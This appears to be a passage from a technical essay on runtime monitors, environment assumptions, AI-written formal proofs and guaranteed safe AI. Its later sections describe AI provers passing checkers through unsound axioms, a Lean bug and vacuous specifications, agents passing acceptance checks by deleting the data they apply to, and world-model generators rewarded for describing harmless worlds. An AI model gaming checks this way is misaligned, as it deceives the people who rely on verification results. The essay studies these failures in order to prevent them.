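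−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The prover does the difficult logical reasoning in advance, so the monitor only does simple arithmetic. The prover also shows that any pair of readings that passes the check is consistent with the model.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 99, and the controller acts every 2 seconds. It may add up to 0.5 litres per second. At that rate, the level should be 99.5 litres after one second. A reading of 99.8 means something is wrong, perhaps a faulty valve, and the monitor reports it before the tank overflows.

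ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- **A controller monitor** checks each command before the system carries it out. Engineers can therefore use a controller that nobody has verified, because the monitor blocks any command that the verified model doesn't allow.
- **A model monitor** compares successive readings with the equations, as in the example above.
- **A prediction monitor** checks whether the current command could lead to an unsafe state if the real system departs from the model by a limited amount. If up to 0.2 litres per second might leak into the tank, a flow of 0.5 could bring it to 100.4 litres, so this monitor would reject the command.

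When a monitor detects a problem, a fallback controller takes over and performs an action that engineers have verified in advance. The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor may detect a departure too late. But no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system can depart arbitrarily far from the model. Monitors also take readings only at intervals, so if the ball is at 4.9 at two successive checks, it may have been above 5 in between. Only an assumption about its motion can rule that out. Since real sensors are imprecise, engineers must also allow some slack in the equation for x⁺, or the monitor will constantly raise false alarms.

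Errors can also enter when engineers turn a verified model into a program that runs on a robot. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to verify that translation and tested the resulting program on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the model matches the physical environment, which the monitors check during operation.

### Learning when the model may be wrong

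Monitors can also restrict an agent that learns by trial and error. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fulton and Platzer did this in 2018 with a controller monitor, which kept the agent to safe actions, and a model monitor, which detected when the model was wrong. The safety guarantee no longer applied once the model was wrong.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to cases where engineers don't know which of several models is right. Each candidate model comes with its own proof and monitors. At every step:

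1. The agent drops any model that can't explain the latest observation.
2. It works out which actions are safe under all the remaining models.
3. It chooses one of those actions and observes the result.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if at least one of the initial models is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car, with an unknown error in how strongly it accelerates and brakes. The agent had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 with their earlier method. The agent can also choose actions that help rule out models, because having fewer models usually leaves it with more safe actions.

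This works well for a fixed physical quantity. Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't know whether its brakes slow it by 2 m/s² or, on a wet floor, by 1 m/s². It starts with the longer reaction distance, 5.35 m for people approaching at up to 1.5 m/s. If it brakes once while nobody is near and measures 2 m/s², it can drop the wet-floor model and react at 2.85 m. But if the floor gets wet in the afternoon, the robot has already dropped the model it needs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because neither model is accurate for the whole day. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models whenever the agent starts a new subtask, which would help only if a subtask started when the floor got wet.

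The method is less useful for upper limits on what people may do. Suppose one model allows people to approach at up to 1.5 m/s and another at up to 3 m/s. Someone who walks at 1 m/s is consistent with both. However many slow walkers the robot sees, it cannot rule out the second model, so it must always react at 4.5 m.

If someone then runs at 4 m/s, the robot has to drop both models. In the published algorithm, the agent may take any action that is safe under every remaining model. With no models left, every action meets that condition, including driving at full speed, so vacuity can also occur in a running system. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the set contains an accurate model, so a designer would have to add a fallback for an empty set.

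Two 2026 papers continue this line of research. *RECREG* is about recovery-based shielding, in which a separate component overrides a learning agent's unsafe actions. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* is about learning the probabilistic models that monitors use.

### Choosing assumptions that a monitor can check

Engineers could also choose their assumptions with monitoring in mind. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose this for AI systems whose surroundings are too complicated to model fully. They point out that it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter for a self-driving car in city traffic. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour would avoid over-constraint but probably produce too many spurious counterexamples to be useful.

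Their alternative, introspective environment modelling, starts from the system. Engineers identify assumptions, ideally the weakest possible, that are sufficient for the system to meet its specification and that it can monitor efficiently while it runs. If a person is involved, the system should also be able to tell them which assumption has failed. A self-driving car that must keep its distance from other objects might monitor the speeds of nearby vehicles, the traffic lights and an estimate of what other drivers intend to do.

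These aims can conflict. For the warehouse robot, the weakest assumption is roughly that nobody will reach the robot before it stops. This is about the future, so no sensor can check it in time. The robot can measure how fast someone is walking now, but a proof that relies on this measurement also needs an assumption about how quickly they can speed up. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may have to settle for a stronger assumption that a monitor can check. In 2017 they reported that extracting such assumptions had worked in simple cases but needed more research to become practical.

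### Would a monitor save the robot?

Suppose the robot that reacts at 1.5 m gets a camera that measures how fast people approach. If anyone exceeds the assumed 0.27 m/s, the monitor makes the robot brake. For a person who approaches at 1.5 m/s, the robot must start reacting at 2.85 m. If the camera needs half a second to measure a speed, the two get another 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 m closer in that time. The camera must therefore detect the person at 4.6 m. In general, for a person who walks at w metres per second and a camera that needs m seconds, the required range is

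1.2 + 1.1w + m(2 + w) metres.

If the camera can see only 2.85 m ahead, the robot hits the person just as it would have without the monitor. The person comes within 1.5 m after about 0.39 s, and the robot's ordinary rule makes it react then, before the camera has finished measuring.

A longer range doesn't help with someone who stands still 2 m in front of the robot and then walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. They violate no assumption until they move, and by then they are already closer than 2.85 m, so even an instant alarm would come too late. To be safe against people who start walking suddenly, a robot that waits for the camera would have to stay 4.6 m away from everyone, whereas a robot with no monitor could react at 2.85 m. So the monitor saves space only if the engineer can also assume that people speed up gradually.

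A late alarm can still show the engineer that the 0.27 m/s limit is false, and Mitsch and Platzer advise revising a model if its monitor often reports violations. But for a monitor to prevent the accident itself, three conditions must hold:

1. Sensors can detect that the assumption is false.
2. The alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work.
3. The fallback is safe without the assumption that failed.

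| Assumption | Can sensors detect a violation? | Is the alarm early enough? | Is the fallback safe without the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approach the robot at up to 1.5 m/s | Yes, with a camera | For someone running at 3 m/s, only if the camera detects them from 7 m away | Yes, if the robot brakes in time |
| The robot's brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s² | Only while it brakes | Not if it first brakes hard in an emergency | No, because the fallback is to brake |
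| The tank's inlet valve works | Yes, from the water level | Yes, if the tank has enough room left | Not if the fallback is to close that valve |
| The intruder flies straight | Yes, by tracking it | It depends on the distance and how sharply it turns | Only if the pilot's aircraft can still get out of the way |
| The pilot complies within 5 seconds | Only after 5 seconds | It depends on the distance that remains | Not if the fallback is new advice to the same pilot |

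An engineer can sometimes change the design so that it meets all three conditions. The robot could test its brakes at the start of each shift, when nobody is near. If the brakes slow it at only 1 m/s², it could limit its speed to 1 m/s. It would then need 0.6 m to stop, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s would cover 1.65 m in that time. The total is 2.25 m, so a reaction distance of 2.85 m would still be enough.

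## Specifications and proofs written by AI

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the specification, the assumptions and the proof. AI systems can now write all three. By late 2026 they had produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics and were formalising results that mathematicians had already proved on paper. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, and released them without formal proofs in August 2026. By 2 October, teams using AI provers had submitted accepted proofs of 40.

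Finding a proof is therefore less often the obstacle. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what they wanted and that its assumptions are true. Proving the theorem used to help with this, because a person who spends months on a theorem is likely to notice if it is suspiciously easy or impossible to prove. Nobody does that work when an AI system returns a finished proof overnight.

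Fonseca and colleagues explained that a bug in verified code survives only if the specification or the tool has a matching fault. An AI system that writes both the code and the specification can weaken this safeguard, because a single misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both.

### How a generated proof can be empty

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to prove that the warehouse robot with the 1.5 m reaction distance never touches a person while it is moving. This is false if people walk at a normal pace, but the system could still produce something that a checker accepts:

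| Shortcut | Example for the robot | What the proof checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false assumption into the proof | "Assume *false*", just before the robot brakes | Can report it |
| Add an axiom | "The robot never touches anyone" | Can report it |
| Use contradictory hypotheses | People approach at no more than 1 m/s and no less than 2 m/s | Accepts the proof |
| Prove a specification that is too weak | "The robot's speed is never negative" | Accepts the proof |
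| Prove a different statement | "The person's position minus the robot's position is never negative", in natural numbers | Accepts the proof |

The last example works because Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 = 0, so the difference can't fall below 0 even if the robot drives through the person.

A checker can report an inserted assumption or an axiom because both are visible in the proof. In Dafny, a programmer can tell the tool to assume *false*, from which every claim follows. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Evaluators can search for both, and Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used collections of Lean problems and found 199 cases of unsound axioms, all in one collection, ProverBench. If a problem file declares its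 own claim as an axiom, an AI prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

These reports can also be wrong. Before version 4.20, Lean had a bug that let one of its proof-search commands report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

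The checker accepts a valid proof from contradictory hypotheses because the conclusion does follow from them. In an early version of one problem, a hypothesis required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. Under the formal definition, some smaller number always was a period. Zero, for example, counted because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could satisfy the hypotheses, so a trivial proof by contradiction was enough.

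### Benchmarks for verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write programs and prove them correct. The benchmark has 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verification tool for Rust). A model receives a specification and usually has five attempts to write code and a proof that the checker accepts. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Those results date from September 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. Progress was already fast then. On an older test, in which the program already exists and the model only has to get it verified, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in just over a year.

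To prevent cheating, the team's script rejected solutions that assumed *false* or contained "sorry", and it stopped models from changing the specification, for instance to one that requires only *true*. Models fill in several separate gaps in a file, so the team also anticipated that a model could open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, making the checker ignore the specification between them, but no model did this.

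These checks protect the specification from the model, but they don't show that it was any good, so the team inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Roughly a quarter of these successes therefore proved something other than what the original task required. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among successes than in the benchmark as a whole.

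Some benchmarks also ask the model to write the specification. *VERINA* (2025), for example, has 189 tasks that combine code, specification and proof, with test suites as a further check. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show why such checks matter in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs written for a set of simple programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

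The figure is low largely because the example in the system's prompt has no postcondition. It has test cases instead, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues say they did not measure a rate of vacuity, since a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and Dafny still proves other things, such as that the program terminates. About 93% of the programs passed the problem set's basic tests, so most of them probably work. But "99.1% verified" suggests that Dafny proved the programs give the right answers, which it was not asked to do in most cases.

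The team's own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a named specification. This helps only if the specification is strong enough. In the paper's example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

On one set of Rust problems, the system produced 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 229 (15%) failed hidden tests. On another, 124 of 1,080 (11%) failed. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. The team then applied stricter checks to the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the first set's tests. One check turns the postcondition into a program and tests whether it rejects wrong answers. Only 535 (41%) passed every check, so a program can be verified and work correctly even though its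 specification also allows wrong results.

### When AI writes the specification

A program's specification can have a precondition as well as a postcondition. The precondition describes the inputs that the program may receive, so it is an environment assumption. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which a language model got both conditions wrong, but the verifier reported no errors. The program swaps a letter between upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. The model's precondition excludes legal inputs such as "+" and "~". Its postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would pass.

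Models also write preconditions that are too weak, but that mistake is easier to notice, as it is on chips. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a problem about rectangles in which two models left out the precondition that all the rectangles except at most one share a common point. Without it, nobody can prove that a correct program meets the specification, so the omission would soon be noticed. A postcondition that is too weak doesn't block the proof in this way. For a problem that asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor, one model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6, and a faulty program could pass verification.

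A model that sees the code may also copy the code's mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of those programs received a valid specification consistent with the requirement. In a smaller number of cases, the faulty program passed verification, more often because its code had misled the model than because the specification was too weak.

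For hardware, *LASA* reports that current AI methods often produce vacuous assertions. It compares eleven earlier tools and lists none that checks for vacuity. The comparison favors *LASA*'s own tool, which does check. Engineers have had automatic vacuity checks for hardware properties since the 1990s and could easily add them to AI tools.

### Finding out what the user meant

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that validating specifications is now the main bottleneck. Intent formalization means translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove every number that appears more than once (1, 3, 4). Only the user knows which is right, so no tool can confirm a specification without some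 evidence of what the user wants.

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, proposes using tests as that evidence. Each test pairs an input with a correct output. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, after the correct outputs are altered to produce wrong ones. Neither measurement requires a finished program.

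For example, a program from Amaral and colleagues returns the elements two lists have in common, but its specification also allows an empty list. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the specification accepts the correct result, [2, 3], so it is sound for this test. Of the wrong results [2, 3, 5], [2] and [], it rejects only the first, so its completeness is one in three. It would reject all three if it also required the result to contain every shared element.

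Expert reviewers had labelled a specification with this gap as "strong". Across the full set, the automated measurements revealed three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the experts had missed. The result still depends on the tests, because a program that alters outputs at random may never produce the mistakes that people and AI systems typically make.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes using tests to catch faulty specifications written by AI. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote Dafny specifications for 110 programs, and Dafny had to prove the expected test results from them. This exposed wrong postconditions that had passed verification, but four programs still had a faulty specification, three with preconditions that were too weak and one with a postcondition that was too strong. The researchers then added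 tests that should fail and reported an error whenever Dafny verified one. With that feedback, the model corrected all four.

A tool can also ask the user directly. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user a possible output for such an input and asks whether it is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study used small, self-contained problems. Lahiri acknowledges that for some real software, such as a machine learning pipeline, it is unclear what a postcondition should be.

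### Theorems that differ from the original

In mathematics, someone has usually written down the intended theorem, but formal translations of it can still be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of such translations, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them only warnings, for instance that a formula might divide by zero, which gives zero in Lean. In 398 cases the tool also produced a certificate that the statement was unprovable, vacuous or otherwise unsound. Half of these are the axioms in ProverBench. Several of the 13 versions are copies of the same collection, so the totals can't be used as an error rate.

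Some errors make a theorem impossible to prove. One ProverBench problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, it gives the general solution as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ,

but x and u should be the other way round. For the solution x = 1, y = 4, u is 2, and 2 + √3 is a power of 2 + √3 while 1 + 2√3 is not. Other errors make a theorem too easy. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

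Errors in formal statements can make a prover's score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Many statements in another collection were too weak, and scores fell when the researchers used a corrected version.

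*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a growing collection that includes many open problems, sorts such errors by origin. Some come from a missing bracket or from forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Others come from conventions that experts leave unstated, from misprints copied from one paper to another, or from mistakes in the original source. By 2 October 2026 the collection had 3,604 statements, and according to Browning and colleagues its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of this kind.

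### Acceptance checks for AI agents

Most work that AI agents do has no formal specification, only an acceptance check such as a test suite. *Bounded Loops* examines how often these checks are empty. It introduces a catalogue of 69 tasks in areas such as law, finance and software, each with its own check.

One task asked an agent to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would then both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The instructions forbade deletion, but the check didn't test for it. Like the robot that covers its sensor, such an agent would meet the written condition by removing the things it applied to.

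Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched documents for citations to the law reports on a reference list, then looked each one up. If an invented citation named a report that wasn't on the list, the search skipped it, so the document passed.

The researchers tested their checks by damaging finished work and seeing whether it still passed. They counted 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. In 34 of these, a check accepted bad work, and in 14 of those 34 it still did so after a partial repair. Two checks rejected good work, and 11 reported that they couldn't run when they should have rejected the work.

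After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged results, but most of that damage was crude, such as emptying a whole file. The researchers then left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that removed a document's content but kept its structure. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 results (23%), including a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no text beneath them. The earlier result had shown only that the checks could catch the damage used to repair them.

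These rates come from one team's catalogue and don't show how common empty checks are elsewhere. Vacuity detection has no automatic equivalent here, because an acceptance check can be any program rather than a formula with replaceable parts. As a partial substitute, the researchers wrote a scanner that looks for tests whose assertions all apply to a list that might be empty. It found 14 such tests in their own software, although its first version missed one of the two common forms.

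The scanner can't find checks that rely on information supplied by the work being checked. In one case, a rule required every approval to include a reason. The check relied on the object that held the reason to report whether it was blank, and an object could be written to report that a blank reason was filled in. The researchers have no automatic tool for this kind of fault.

### Can AI audit the assumptions?

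The best evidence that AI can find errors human reviewers miss comes from Browning and colleagues, who spent ten months translating 50 theorems by hand and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for errors, partly by trying to disprove special cases. The models found nothing significant in 32 of the theorems. In 11, they found translation mistakes that the human reviewers had missed. In the other seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false.

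Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. For example, one paper bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the bound is 0 but the probability is positive, so the theorem needs the unstated assumption that ℓ is at least 2. Still, these papers had passed peer review at a leading mathematics journal. Nobody planted errors, so we can't tell from the study how many errors the models missed, but Browning and colleagues report that no further mistakes have been found since the release.

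Earlier models raised many more false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such a model can still save time if a person reviews its warnings.

People aren't a perfect standard either. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translations of 227 textbook statements into Lean. A two-stage review that begins with Claude Opus 5.5 missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed, but most of the human reviewers had also accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrongly present a linear algebra exercise as an example of a missing hypothesis. They write that the theorem requires a finite-dimensional space, but it holds in any vector space if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does.

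An AI auditor may also share blind spots with the AI system that wrote the proof. *Bounded Loops* cites a related study in which two copies of one model worked on the same missions. In 90% of the missions where at least one copy failed, both failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, which is a reason to have a proof audited by a different model from the one that wrote it.

All of these audits compare a formal statement with something else, such as a published theorem, a set of tests or a user's answers. An assumption about the physical world may have no such counterpart. A language model might well flag the 0.27 m/s limit in the robot's proof, because it is common knowledge that people walk faster. But it couldn't determine from the files whether the warehouse floor is wet or the brakes are worn, so someone has to take measurements in the warehouse.

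## What the record implies for AI safety proofs built on world models

Measuring the warehouse floor can test a proof only if someone has written down what the proof assumes about the floor. In guaranteed safe AI, those assumptions belong in the world model. Proponents of this approach want to build world models for systems much harder to describe than a warehouse, including power grids, supply chains and machines that make DNA to order.

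### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues, sets three conditions for calling a system guaranteed safe:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
2. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges as the computation runs for longer.
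3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates those effects.

A model over-approximates when it allows more than can really happen, such as people approaching at up to 3 m/s in a warehouse where nobody exceeds 1.5 m/s. The third condition effectively bans over-constraint, but the definition includes no test of whether a developer has met it.

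In the formal version, if the system takes action a in state s, the model returns a set m(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state and what the system then observes. A specification φ assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π and model m, and the verifier computes or estimates this number. For the robot, it could be the highest collision probability the model allows. The model might include a probability of brake failure, such as one in ten million stops, and nondeterminism in how people move, such as approaching at any speed up to 1.5 m/s. The verifier can then average over brake failures but must assume the worst case for how people approach.

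Because φ depends on both the policy π and the world model m, a developer who gets a bad result can improve it by changing either one.

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The warehouse examples here are illustrations:

| Level | World model | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The robot learned from recordings in which nobody ran |
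| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test against models made by people | The network proposes rules for how people move, and developers check that it takes published walking speeds seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Safety engineers have reviewed every rule, including the 1.5 m/s limit |
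| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof derives the braking distance from mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The software never requests more than 2 m/s" |

One system can mix levels, as the robot would have to. Its braking distance can be calculated from mechanics, but the 1.5 m/s limit on human speed cannot, because it describes how people behave in warehouses. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 m/s, so a model based only on human physical limits would require a reaction distance of 1.2 + 1.1 × 12 = 14.4 m.

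*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that anyone can build an accurate, interpretable model of human behaviour, and notes that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. It recommends nondeterminism instead, as in the robot theorem, because that keeps the model readable.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks each output before it takes effect.

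In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), programme director Dalrymple explained a change of plan. ARIA had been about to choose a team to train specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple expected general-purpose AI to acquire many of these abilities anyway, and therefore cancelled the selection. The programme would instead widen its toolkit for modelling and verification, possibly starting with a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

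Nora Ammann, who has since become programme director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that ARIA moved £18 million from AI training to the toolkit, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now begins with cybersecurity and plans to expand to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and runtime monitors that compare observations with the model. These are aims for a programme that runs until the end of 2027, so they don't yet show that such reviews work.

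Cybersecurity is a good place to start because its environment is unusually easy to over-approximate. An attacker on the internet can send a firewall any sequence of bits, and the model can allow every sequence, so nobody has to guess which ones an attacker might send. The model would still leave out attacks by other routes, such as a stolen password.

### Old failures in new models

The failures that engineers found in chips and software could all recur in a world model. For each one, an existing check carries over, at least in part:

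| Failure | How it could appear in a warehouse model | Check that carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous event can't occur | No forklift ever uses a certain shortcut | Ask for a run with a forklift there | A list of events to ask for |
| Every policy passes | Simulated people always step aside | Replace the policy with an arbitrary or hostile one | An exhaustive search, if the model is a large neural network |
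| Someone narrowed the model until the proof finished | The speed limit on people falls after each counterexample | Compare each version with recordings, and list what has become unreachable | Recordings of rare behaviour |
| Modules assume each other's guarantees | Forklifts stop if robots keep out of their lane, and robots keep out if forklifts stop | Prove that the connections are sound | Written guarantees for people and organisations |
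| The policy makes the model false | The robot covers its sensor | Search for a policy that can force an assumption to fail | A full account of how the policy can affect its surroundings |

Cover properties need some adaptation for learned models, which rarely make an event strictly impossible and are more likely to give it a tiny probability. The tool may therefore find a run with a forklift in the shortcut even if the model's probability implies that this happens once a century. The developer should compare that probability with an outside figure, such as the rate in the site's traffic log.

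The test for environment guarantees may become more useful for AI than it was for chips. A developer could train a policy to cause as many collisions as possible inside the model. If it causes none, the model probably makes collisions too hard to cause, or the specification is too weak. With a level 1 simulator, this is only a test, because a better-trained policy might have caused a collision.

Narrowing is the failure that automation is most likely to make worse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that a language model write world models as programs. A verifier checks each program, and the language model revises it if the verifier finds a counterexample. The paper also suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for training the language model. The language model could easily earn this reward by describing a world in which nothing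 dangerous happens. The agent collects new experience after each round, which can expose a false world model, but only in the places the agent visits.

A policy can also invalidate its model in subtler ways than covering a sensor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. It advises developers to assume that powerful AI will create situations its training data didn't contain.

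### An independent list of what can happen

Most of the gaps in the table exist because there is no independent list of legal environment behaviour. A chip engineer who suspects an over-constraint can often look up which inputs the bus protocol permits. For the warehouse, the ISO standard on machine safety provides walking speeds that don't come from the robot's proof.

No comparable document lists everything that customers, hackers, patients or markets might do in response to an AI agent. Developers could assemble a partial list from accident reports, recordings, standards and the judgement of people who work in the area. The level 2 test, in which a learned model must give enough weight to models from the scientific literature, is a version of this idea. But the list is useful only if it is independent of the world model. For example, a test set drawn from the same recordings as the training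 data will usually lack the same events.

Data on failures will be scarce. In one experiment in *When World Models Lie* (2026), researchers trained a robot's world model and its measure of safety on 3,000 scripted runs in a simulator, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Nobody can collect data on that many real collapses of a national power grid. A simulator can produce them, but it may not match the real grid.

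### How small errors add up

A model can have errors and still support a weaker guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula. Suppose the verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The first step then stays within the model with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, so does the second, again with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. The proof applies whenever all n steps stay within the model, so the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

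(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take about 17 minutes:

| Error probability per step | Steps | Time | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 288,000 | One eight-hour shift | 0.75 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 72 million | 250 shifts | Almost 0 |

These are lower limits, and the true values may be higher because many model errors are harmless, such as when someone runs away from the robot at 4 m/s. But the bound falls towards zero as n grows unless ε is exactly zero.

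The paper suggests certifying a system for a short period and verifying it again before the next one. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't by itself reduce the risk over a whole shift. If each 17-minute period has a guarantee of 0.99, a shift of 29 periods has a guarantee of about 0.75. The check between periods can reduce that risk only if it finds errors in the model before they cause a failure.

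Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, study AI agents whose proposed actions pass through a controlling program. They require ε to limit the chance that an assumption fails at the next step, given everything that has happened so far, so an average failure rate isn't enough. If people exceed the assumed speed in one step per million over a whole day, but in one step per hundred during a fire drill, the guarantee for the fire drill must use one per hundred.

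With that condition, the errors don't have to be independent. Zhong and Zhu add up ε over all the steps, and the chance of leaving the safe states is at most that total. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 steps, the total is 0.01, in line with the formula above. For ε = 10⁻⁴ it is 1, which guarantees nothing, so the product gives a slightly better bound.

Zhong and Zhu also warn against using ε to cover whatever the modellers forgot. If the model omits forklifts, the chance of meeting one isn't known to be small. They call such an omission a specification failure, and it remains one until someone supplies a probability model for it.

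Collecting enough evidence for a small ε is also hard. A guarantee of 0.99 for one shift requires an ε of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the developer watches the robot work and sees no model error in N independent steps, they can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. They would therefore need 86 million error-free steps, or about 300 shifts. But 300 shifts without a collision would support the same claim about collisions without a model or a proof. So the proof adds something only if the evidence for the model comes from another source, such as mechanics, or if the same evidence can support proofs about many policies.

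### The error rate where the policy goes

Evidence gathered under one policy may not apply to another. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appeared in the training data, so the world model predicts that it is safe.

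Suppose the model errs once in a million steps in the corridor and once in a hundred in the shortcut. The old policy spent one step in 100,000 in the shortcut, so its data give an average error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. For a run of 10,000 steps, that suggests a guarantee of 0.99. The new policy spends 100 of its 10,000 steps in the shortcut. Its guarantee is

0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.999999⁹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The model hasn't changed, and the measured average was correct for the old policy, but ε has to hold in the states the new policy reaches.

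Training itself can lead a policy into such places. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If forklifts slow traffic in the real shortcut but are missing from the model, the shortcut looks faster than it is, and training will steer the robot into it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used to train a policy cannot by itself certify that policy, because the policy was optimised on the same errors that the audit has to find. A developer could certify the policy with a second model, but that model would need different training data, since otherwise both might lack forklifts.

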